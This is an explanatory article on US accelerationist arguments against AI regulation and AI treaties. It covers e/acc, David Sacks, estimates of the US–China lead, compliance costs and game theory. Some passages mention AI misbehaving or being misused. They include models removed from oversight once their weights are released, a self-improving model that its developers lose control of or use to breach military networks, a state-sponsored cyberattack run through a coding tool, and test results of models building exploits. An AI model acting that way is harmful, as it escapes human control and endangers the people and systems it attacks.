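# Accelerationist opposition to AI regulation and international AI treaties in US policy

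## Who the accelerationists are and what they oppose

In American AI policy, accelerationism is the view that companies should develop artificial intelligence as fast as possible, with few legal limits. Its supporters include heads of venture capital firms, campaign donors and, since January 2025, White House advisers. They oppose most domestic rules written specifically for AI. They also oppose international agreements that would oblige governments to limit what their AI companies build, arguing mainly that a treaty would slow American developers and that China would sign it and then break it.

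People can be accelerationists in this sense without accepting the name. Some use it proudly, while others came to support the same policies through investing, party politics or rivalry with China, and argue for them without drawing on accelerationist philosophy.

### The online movement and Andreessen's essays

The accelerationists take their name from "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes a mix of approval, criticism and bafflement in response. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The label plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time and had made preventing AI catastrophe one of its main causes. In a March 2023 online conversation with Andreessen,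 recorded in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) base their case against regulation on thermodynamics and biology. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, that life is one result, and that intelligence speeds up the process. On this view, firms and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, which makes capitalism itself a form of intelligence. They also cite Fisher's theorem, which holds that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. They conclude that regulation slows adaptation by narrowing the range of things people try, and that no regulator can see enough of a chaotic economy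 to steer it.

Only the last two steps of the argument matter much for policy, and neither depends on the physics. The universe's tendency towards something is not a reason to help it along. A reader commenting on the post illustrated this with a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated because her nutrients will feed younger organisms. The variance argument, meanwhile, relies on selection improving a population by discarding its failures, which doesn't help if a single failure could destroy the whole population, as AI safety researchers fear.

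Beff's *Notes* barely mentions China, except as an example of total surveillance. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, linked the case for speed to competition with China in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He dismissed the fear that machines would turn on people, arguing that machines have no goals. The "single greatest risk of AI", he wrote, was that China would win global dominance and spread its use of AI for controlling populations (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He ended his discussion of China with the words "We win, they lose" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

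The same essay makes an argument about motives that accelerationists still use. Andreessen divided supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who stand to make money from the rules. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted his line that the trouble with the bootleggers "is that they win". This is usually called regulatory capture, where firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. It does happen, and it is a fair worry about any licensing scheme. But it doesn't bear on whether the Baptists are right, and the same suspicion applies to opponents of regulation, because an investor in AI companies also profits when there are no rules.

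By October 2023 Andreessen had adopted the label outright. Andreessen (2023) wrote "We believe in accelerationism" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and defined it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He listed "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names for a campaign against technology, and Jezos and bayeslord among the movement's "patron saints". He also had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, as 404 Media noted in *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*. The headline slightly simplifies his claim, which was that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and that such deaths are "a form of murder". The claim assumes that faster AI saves more people than it kills, which is the point in dispute.

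The free-market argument and the argument about racing China are less compatible than the essays suggest. If markets should run free because no planner can steer them, that is as true in China as in the United States, and a treaty would be a mistake even if every party kept it. But if the concern is that China might get ahead, a treaty that held China to the same limits would resolve it, at least in principle. Anyone who relies on the race argument therefore also has to argue that no such treaty can be reached or enforced, and much of the debate in Washington is about that claim.

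### Where the race came from

The idea of an AI race with China predates Andreessen's use of it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American fear of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed at once, and the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article comparing the moment to the space race. The Chinese plan also set a 2025 target for a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments, which fits poorly with the picture of China as a rival without rules.

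In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used competition with China to argue for lighter regulation. Senators had called him in over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. He told them that if the law held American companies back in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", though he accepted in the same answer that companies should get special consent for face recognition.

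Three years later the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, started from the same rivalry but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about government. The commission wanted more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or models abroad. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China. By the time Andreessen wrote, people were already using the race with China to argue both for a stronger state and for weaker regulation.

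Transformer argues that the AI race with China is overstated and that companies promoted the idea to escape oversight. The magazine's main funder also pays for work on catastrophic AI risk, so the magazine has a stake in the debate, but that does not change the sequence of public events. Its claim about the companies' motive is weaker because it rests largely on who gained, and a company can benefit from saying something true. As more direct evidence against the race itself, the magazine points to Beijing's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, which focuses on spreading AI through industry and never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

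### The officials

David Sacks, an investor and podcast host, became President Trump's AI and crypto czar in 2025 and has made the accelerationist case more often than anyone else in government. He argues that rules hold back only the side that obeys them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

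Sacks has since added arguments about the fear of AI. In August 2025, in a post covered in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", because five American companies were competing on frontier models, the most capable models of the day, and none had pulled far ahead. This answers the worry that one company or system would dominate, but it leaves open whether any of the five models might be dangerous, and hard competition could make each company less careful. In November, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he blamed AI's unpopularity on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it. Two months later, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose the race.

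Sacks accepts that AI companies should be subject to some law. By September 2026, when Constantin (2026) called him the former AI czar in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he was arguing that developers should be disciplined by product liability rather than a system of government approvals. Liability makes a company pay after its product does harm, whereas approval requires it to satisfy an official beforehand. The same month, he told CBS News that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic", in an interview published as *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Liability works tolerably well for limited, traceable harms but badly for a harm so large that no company could pay for it.

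Sriram Krishnan joined the White House from Andreessen Horowitz and was senior policy adviser on AI until June 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks officials' ties to business. In a conversation reported in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he defined winning the race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. He has also called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

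Krishnan's own definition of the race as one for market share weakens the case against a narrow treaty. If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, as many in the Biden administration believed, any pause is frightening. In a race for market share, by contrast, limiting a few of the most dangerous systems sacrifices much less, because customers can still buy everything below the limit. Krishnan's dismissal of AGI, which is one reason for thinking a treaty unnecessary, also gets harder to defend as models improve.

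Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office and was once a managing director at the data company Scale AI, has spoken most directly about international bodies. He told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected their efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President J.D. Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. But in the same speech he asked for international regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it.

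It is harder to establish which of these men would refuse the label than what they argue. Vance has come closest to distancing himself from it. In March 2025, at a conference hosted by Andreessen Horowitz, he called himself a proud member of two tribes, the techno-optimists and the populists. Critics tend to use the word less carefully. In *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, Metcalf (2025) traced a line from the philosopher Nick Land, who welcomed the dissolution of human institutions by capital and machines, through e/acc to the second Trump administration. Andreessen does cite Land, so that link is real. But Metcalf quotes nothing from Sacks, Krishnan, Kratsios or Vance, whose public arguments are about markets and China and show no sign that they want machines to replace people.

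### Hawks, libertarians and populists

China hawks are the allies most easily mistaken for accelerationists. A hawk's first aim is to deny China power and technology, and the two groups disagree over chip exports. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants both tighter export controls and rules for AI at home. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced two bills in 2025, one to cut American AI off from China and another to make developers submit advanced models to federal evaluation. A hawk can also favour a treaty if it restrains China more than it restrains the United States.

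Libertarian critics of regulation share the accelerationists' dislike of prior approval. Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), holds that the law should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise, and Sacks's preference for liability is close to that view. But a consistent libertarian distrusts subsidies and government direction of industry as well as regulators, while accelerationists welcome state power that speeds up AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would remove regulatory barriers, but it would also speed up data-centre projects and government purchases of AI, above all by the Pentagon.

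Populist conservatives belong to the same party but often want the opposite. They distrust AI companies over jobs, children and concentrated power. In *Failing the Future*, a critique urging accelerationists to moderate, Leicht expects the anti-AI message to dominate both flanks of American politics by 2028. He names Hawley on the right and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left as candidates who might call for a pause. He sums up what accelerationists have asked for as "hands off". His main example is preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Some populist quarrels with these officials have been about issues other than AI. The outcry on the right over Krishnan's appointment came from hostility to Indians and to his support for immigration, as Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024) explained.

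### From a dialogue to a treaty

"Global governance", the phrase Kratsios used, can cover instruments that require very different things of a government. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. Two of the examples come from the Cold War because nuclear rivals developed these forms first.

| Instrument | What a government takes on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Turning up and talking | US–China talks on AI in Geneva, May 2024 |
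| Incident channel | Keeping a line open for warnings and questions in an emergency | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 |
| Joint declaration | Stated aims, with no penalty for ignoring them | The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which the United States and China both endorsed |
| Shared testing standards | Measuring models in the same way as other countries | Joint tests by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024 |
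| Binding agreement with verification | Limits on the state or its companies, and a means for each side to check the other | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, with on-site inspections |

The objection that an agreement would slow American developers applies only to measures that limit what they do. Only the bottom row clearly does this, since the diplomatic meetings in Geneva and the emergency line in the top two rows would not slow any company's model training. Shared tests fall in between because they burden developers little while voluntary, but could cause real delay if a law required models to pass them before release.

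The objection about cheating applies only to promises worth breaking. If the United States held back its best models under a treaty and China secretly did not, America could lose its months-long lead over China's best models. China would gain much less by lying in a dialogue, because the Americans would have given up nothing in return. The two governments linked by the hotline set it up because they trusted each other very little.

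Even weak instruments, such as talks and declarations, have drawbacks. Talks can reveal what a country's models can do, or give Beijing a place to bargain over export controls. A declaration may put more pressure on companies that face a free press than on companies that do not. Accelerationists can also argue that each small step builds pressure for the next until a treaty seems like the natural outcome, but that political prediction needs its own evidence.

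American officials have been inconsistent about which forms of international engagement on AI they will accept. At the Paris summit, the United States declined to sign even a non-binding statement. Yet in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was in line to lead official talks on AI with China, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cited. Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard".

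## The argument that a treaty would slow the United States

One argument against an AI treaty is that its limits would slow American companies and let the countries behind them catch up. McBride and Thierer (2025) make this argument most fully in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They write that if the United States accepted new limits, other nations would use the opening to "catch up or potentially even race ahead". They think it wise for countries to discuss AI safety, but foolish for the United States to accept formally binding constraints.

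David Sacks has put a number on what America could lose. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported his warning in June that overregulation could cost the country a lead of six to nine months. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The American lead over China is short.
2. Safety rules cost developers time.
3. Time lost in the United States hands the lead to China.
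4. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers the rules address.
5. Therefore the United States should not accept limits on its AI companies.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Rules that delayed US developers by only a few days would preserve even a short lead, and a lead that China could erase within months by copying US advances might not justify much risk.

### How long the lead is

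In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, topped coding leaderboards within a day. Sacks said it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). The investor Vinod Khosla instead blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked what American companies were getting for a trillion dollars of investment when China had spent so much less. The leaderboard results don't show which of them was right. But Trump had cancelled Biden's executive order on AI eighteen months earlier, so Sacks's remark is more convincing as a warning about future rules than as an explanation of K3.

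Coding rankings are also a poor guide to the overall lead. Researchers usually estimate that lead by finding an older American model that scores as well as the newest Chinese one, then counting the days between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December with a general index of ability. The best open-weight model, K3's successor Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. K3 had been 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights.

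Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is only a stand-in for comparing the two countries, but a usable one because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. He also counts only public models. American labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make their true lead longer, though Chinese labs could be holding models back too.

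Every leading model since 2023 has been American, according to an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This data ends around the close of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January at four months.

The lead is longer in hacking. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That summer, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On its 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American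 models released four months earlier. The institute also tested models in simulated attacks on whole networks. In one attack of 32 steps, which the testers estimated would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these attacks show what a model can do against an easy target.

K3 did worse at hacking than its coding rank would suggest. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 per cent overall in tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete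 working attack.

These estimates differ partly because their methods differ. Companies release models at intervals, so the newest Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an older American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that matching it to the next model above skews the estimate one way and matching it to the next model below skews it the other, and that fitting smooth curves to both countries' scores avoids the problem. Raschka matches upwards, which makes the gap look slightly shorter than it is. The estimate also depends on the date: K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

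Sacks's figure of six to nine months is close to the current gap in hacking and to Epoch AI's older estimate of the average gap between the countries. Raschka found a gap at most half as long in general ability, the broadest recent measure. The lead is short by all three measures, as Sacks said.

### What safety rules cost

McBride and Thierer don't estimate how much rules delay AI companies. Their closest example is that numerous AI companies have refused to release models to European consumers. This is a real drawback of European law for those consumers, but it is weak evidence that rules slow companies down in building models.

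The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the slowdown in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, which place broadly similar requirements on the biggest companies. The companies must publish a safety policy and the rules they set for their models' behaviour, and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. They must also test whether their models could help someone hack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and tell the government if they could.

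Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on budgets that Alexander put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would need $25 million to do the same. Training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about a thousandth of that. People at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested a total of one per cent of training costs. He added perhaps another one per cent for the demands he expected next, which were outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

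He then applied this to computing power, the main source of the American advantage. He estimated that the United States had ten times as much as China, which gave it a lead of one to two years. If rules raised the cost of training by one or two per cent, a tenfold advantage would become roughly 9.8-fold. By his conversion of computing power into time, that would be a one-off loss of three to six days. More recent data suggest that the advantage is somewhat smaller but still large. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

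Alexander favours the rules, and his estimate is rough and relies on what a few lab employees told him. It still helps show the scale of the effect, which he compared with that of export controls, using projections by the think tank Institute for Progress of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would be ten, and if Washington let companies sell advanced chips to China, it would be about two. Using the same conversion from computing power to time, a fall from ten to two would shorten America's lead by eight to seventeen months. Sacks has opposed safety rules on the grounds that they threaten that lead, while working to loosen chip controls. Anyone who considers a one per cent cost intolerable needs a very strong case for keeping China on American chips.

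Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This research is reasonable evidence that rules don't always cripple an industry, but it is weaker evidence about an AI race measured in months, since car makers had years to adapt to emissions standards.

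Alexander's figure also covers only testing and disclosure. A binding treaty might require companies to wait before using a new model, or to stop at a set level of ability, and either could delay them by months.

### How much of the lead a delay would use up

If only the United States has the rules, and they delay its developers by *d* each year while China keeps its pace, a US lead of *L* falls to *L* − *d* after one year.

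Rules that slow American work by one per cent would delay it by 3.65 days a year, so a 93-day lead would last about 25 years. If the slowdown is ten times Alexander's estimate, the delay would be 36.5 days a year, and the lead would be gone in under three years.

Waits would cause much longer delays. A proposal that Dario Amodei made in November 2026 includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If American companies went through two such generations in a year, they would lose 120 to 180 days. That is an upper limit, because during the wait researchers could keep improving data, testing ideas and building data centres with the models they already had.

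China's pace may also depend on America's. If half of Chinese progress comes from studying and copying American models, then every two days of American delay would also delay China by one day. The table shows these cases for the 93-day lead that Raschka measured and for a seven-month (210-day) lead. The halves are illustrative, since nobody has measured either share.

| Case | Days lost relative to China in a year | What remains of a 93-day lead | What remains of a 210-day lead |
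|---|---|---|---|
| American rules that slow work by 1% | Under 4 | 89 days | 206 days |
| Two American waits, all progress stops | 120 to 180 | China leads by 27 to 87 days | 30 to 90 days |
| Two American waits, half the progress continues | 60 to 90 | 3 to 33 days | 120 to 150 days |
| The same, and half of Chinese progress depends on American models | 30 to 45 | 48 to 63 days | 165 to 180 days |
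| Both countries wait equally | 0 | 93 days | 210 days |

The accelerationists' argument doesn't hold for modest rules, but it has force against long delays that only the United States observes. McBride, Thierer and Sacks tend to speak of regulation in general, which hides this difference.

Under a mutual limit, the American lead becomes *L* minus the difference between the American and Chinese delays, so equal delays leave it unchanged. Their timing still matters. Suppose developers must wait whenever a model passes a certain level of ability. With a 93-day lead and a 90-day wait, American developers would reach that level first, stop, and resume with the Chinese three days behind them. Chinese developers would then have to start their own wait, and the lead would return to 93 days. Before the lead recovered, the United States would be relying on China to stop as agreed. The other main argument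 against a treaty is about whether China would do so.

A permanent ceiling on AI capability would hurt the leading country more than a delay would. If the United States and China agree never to build models above some level, the United States reaches that level first and has to stop while China catches up, so its lead in released models disappears even if both countries comply. Accelerationists rarely separate this objection from the concern that China would cheat, but it is the stronger of the two because promises and inspections cannot resolve it. Supporters of a ceiling have to argue that it is better for the two countries to be equal at a safe level than for the United States to lead at a dangerous one.

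### Objections that would survive a mutual limit

Some accelerationists would oppose a treaty even if it didn't reduce the United States' lead, partly because of regulatory capture. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, so they may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't meet. A treaty would make the problem worse because treaties are harder for governments to amend than ordinary laws. McBride and Thierer suspect foreign governments of similar motives, arguing that countries without leading AI companies are trying to hold back the country that has them.

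How serious this is depends on whom the rules cover. The laws whose costs Alexander estimated apply only to the biggest developers. He contrasts them with Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. He thinks a law like that could discourage small organisations from using AI and leave some markets to whichever company had the best legal team. A size threshold partly addresses regulatory capture, though lobbyists can try to move it later. Lobbyists also push for looser rules. The chip maker Nvidia, for example, has lobbied hard to sell advanced chips to China.

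In September 2026 Sacks directed the suspicion at AI companies that had called for a slowdown, asking why they needed the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented this as exposing a bluff. The question is fair, but Sacks's own argument about China suggests an answer. A company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors that don't, just as he says a country would. A company could therefore want a common rule without wanting to shut anyone out, and its motive has to be judged from the rule it asks for.

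The other reason is Thierer's principle of permissionless innovation, under which the law deals with harms as they appear. The rationale is that nobody can tell in advance which uses of a technology will be valuable, so a rule imposed beforehand may block benefits that no one ever sees. McBride and Thierer apply this to treaties by asking exactly what states would be agreeing to. They point out that people within a single country disagree about what a safe or "aligned" model is, and that rival governments will disagree more. They add that limits on what AI systems can do might restrict speech that the First Amendment protects.

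A treaty wouldn't have to define alignment, however. It could limit measurable things, such as training compute or the length of a waiting period. And dealing with harms after they occur works only if someone can still act on them. AISI notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them, and the developer cannot recall them. Any useful decision about a dangerous model therefore has to come before release. The permissionless approach still makes sense for most uses of AI, where mistakes are small and correctable, but it is poorly suited to the few systems that a treaty would probably cover.

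### What China gains and what a lead is worth

The claim that slowing American development would give China the lead assumes that Chinese developers would keep advancing if American developers stopped. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company disclosed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked at scale. Competitors redirected their efforts towards it, including DeepSeek, which released R1 four months later.

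Knowledge also leaks through unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to its models, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson expect espionage to add to this, because AI companies guard their systems less well than governments guard nuclear secrets. If Chinese labs mostly follow at a fixed distance, going faster won't leave them further behind, but better security might. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that a safety law could therefore lengthen the US lead, since SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft.

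The American lead still has value even though the technology leaks. Arbel and Tokson themselves mention two technologies, stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, in which leaders have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories and practical know-how. They consider AI closer to software, but it also depends on enormous quantities of chips, where the United States is well ahead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, and concludes that such advantages evaporate. Each advantage does disappear, but American companies kept producing new ones as the old ones spread, so an American model has led Epoch AI's record the whole time since 2023. An accelerationist can fairly argue that this is the reason not to slow down.

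A lead of a few months probably brings little commercial advantage. Arbel and Tokson note that AI products have few network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it. Customers switch between models over price and convenience, and the companies change places on the leaderboards from month to month. Military advantages also spread, though more slowly. The space race ended when someone landed on the Moon, but Arbel and Tokson see no equivalent moment in AI, unless one country used a temporary advantage to disable the other permanently.

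They recognise one serious exception, AI that improves itself. If a sufficiently advanced model could build a better successor, which could then build a better one still, a small head start might become enormous. They reply that returns to research usually diminish, and that the need for chips, factories and electricity would slow the process until competitors caught up.

This is the weakest part of their case. A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If ability (measured on some scale where doubling makes sense) doubles once a year, a developer three months ahead has a model about 19 per cent better than its rival's. If ability doubles every three months, that developer's model is twice as good. Self-improvement could therefore make a three-month lead more valuable without lengthening it, and the leader might need only one fast period to do something decisive, such as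 breaking into the other side's military networks. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not on any network. They may well be right, but a government planning for the worst would want stronger assurance.

The possibility that a model could quickly improve itself also makes going fast more dangerous, because its developers would have less time to understand it. If they made a mistake, the country that built the model first would also be the first to lose control of it.

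### Whether losing the lead is worse than the dangers

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has stated the last premise openly. In remarks that Arbel and Tokson quote, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose aims don't quite match their users'. McBride and Thierer made a milder case for a similar view in January 2025, writing that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and that American leadership would benefit the world as well as the United States.

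Part of that assessment is out of date, at least on cyberattacks, which they also counted among the exaggerated fears. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, in the American models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But the same finding gives accelerationists an argument. Software companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before open-weight models with similar skills become available to everyone. AISI describes this gap as preparation time. A rule that held back American models while Chinese developers carried on would give defenders fewer months to prepare.

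Abiri thinks governments that drop AI safeguards make their countries less secure at every stage. In the near term, he argues, they make cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation easier. Later, they let the ability to make biological weapons spread from a handful of state laboratories to small groups. Eventually, they push companies into deploying systems that nobody can control. Each government drops its safeguards because it fears that the other will, and both end up more exposed. He calls this mutually assured deregulation, after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

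Abiri's argument supports domestic rules for dangers from American models and an international agreement for dangers from Chinese ones. Some of the harm from a badly tested American model would fall on Americans, through accidents or misuse by its own customers. The United States therefore benefits from domestic rules even if China has none, and modest rules would slow it by only days. But American law can't reach a model that a Chinese company builds and gives away. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3, one such model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. However strictly Washington had regulated American companies, anyone could still have downloaded that model. To limit the release of the next one, the United States would need an agreement that Chinese developers kept.

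## The argument that China would break its commitments

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that China would sign a treaty and then break it. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published the paper in July, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They are China hawks more than accelerationists, but they agree with accelerationists about speed, writing that "going as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way to stay ahead.

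### Why Dodge and Hochberg expect cheating

Dodge and Hochberg base their argument on a difference between the American and Chinese legal systems. When the United States signs a treaty, its courts and agencies more or less make American companies obey it. In China the Communist Party controls the courts, so its leaders can sign the same treaty and make sure that nobody at home follows it. Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing wants AI arms control partly for this reason. They say China has followed the same pattern in trade, accepting the benefits of its agreements while using state power to stop other governments from enforcing its obligations.

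Accelerationists also argue that China is behind in frontier models and the chips that run them, so it would gain if other countries slowed down, and gain more if it sped up meanwhile. They see China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to spread American technology and slow the United States. They also point out that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool that year to attack about thirty organisations and got into roughly four.

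They cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They also argue that a country that obeys a ban stops learning about the weapon, while one that cheats keeps learning. They conclude that the chance of any treaty limiting advanced AI work in autocracies is "essentially zero".

Dodge and Hochberg complain that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China only twice, and that the administration's defence strategy promises a "decent peace" with China without saying why Beijing would want one. In the journal version of their paper, they also criticise a vague Commerce Department letter of June 2026 that told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled. Anthropic then withdrew the models from public release. Dodge and Hochberg want strict controls on chips, cloud access, software and the movement of skilled people.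 David Sacks, who would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips, uses the same distrust of China to support nearly the opposite export policy.

Their own position also has some tension. They say nobody can inspect or cap computing power, but the controls they want would require officials to know where the chips are. They concede that enforcement has serious gaps today.

The legal contrast is partly right, but it overstates how reliably American courts enforce treaties. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that many treaty obligations don't bind American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Texas then executed a man whose case the International Court of Justice had told the United States to review. An AI treaty would probably need a statute before it bound any company. Once Congress passed one, secret cheating would be hard because American employees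 can go to the press and rivals can sue. Chinese employees and journalists have much less freedom to expose a breach, which is a better reason for worry than the difference in treaty law.

The party's power over the courts can also help it keep a promise. Beijing already makes AI companies register algorithms and submit to security assessments, and no judge could stop it from imposing a training limit. The legal contrast therefore shows that China's leaders could cheat, without establishing that they would.

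The claim that China seeks to slow the leader in AI has limited support. By July 2026 the organisation that Dodge and Hochberg warned about had 29 founding signatories and a headquarters in Shanghai, but no major Western democracy had joined. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes it as an initiative to build infrastructure and capacity in poorer countries. It has no means of delaying an American company. Dodge and Hochberg are right that a country in China's position would benefit from a freeze, but Beijing's main proposals have concerned access and influence.

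### When cheating would pay

The disagreement can be described with game theory. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit their most advanced AI, and each can keep the limits or race ahead. The table ranks the four outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American score first, under two assumptions about what the countries want.

| | China keeps the limits | China races |
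|---|---|---|
| **The United States keeps the limits** | Prisoner's dilemma: 3, 3. Stag hunt: 4, 4 | Prisoner's dilemma: 1, 4. Stag hunt: 1, 3 |
| **The United States races** | Prisoner's dilemma: 4, 1. Stag hunt: 3, 1 | Both games: 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, China does better by racing, whatever the United States does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the Americans keep the limits, and 2 instead of 1 if they don't. The same is true for the United States. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the limits.

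The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts. In this game, China's best outcome is mutual restraint. Its payoff is 4 if both countries keep the limits and 3 if it cheats while the United States keeps them, so it races only if it expects the United States to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each government expects the other to do.

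Dodge and Hochberg need to assume prisoner's dilemma preferences only for China. They think American institutions would keep the United States from cheating, so they see it as choosing between a payoff of 1 if it keeps limits that China breaks and a payoff of 2 if it races. On their reasoning, even a president who most wanted mutual restraint should refuse to sign an agreement.

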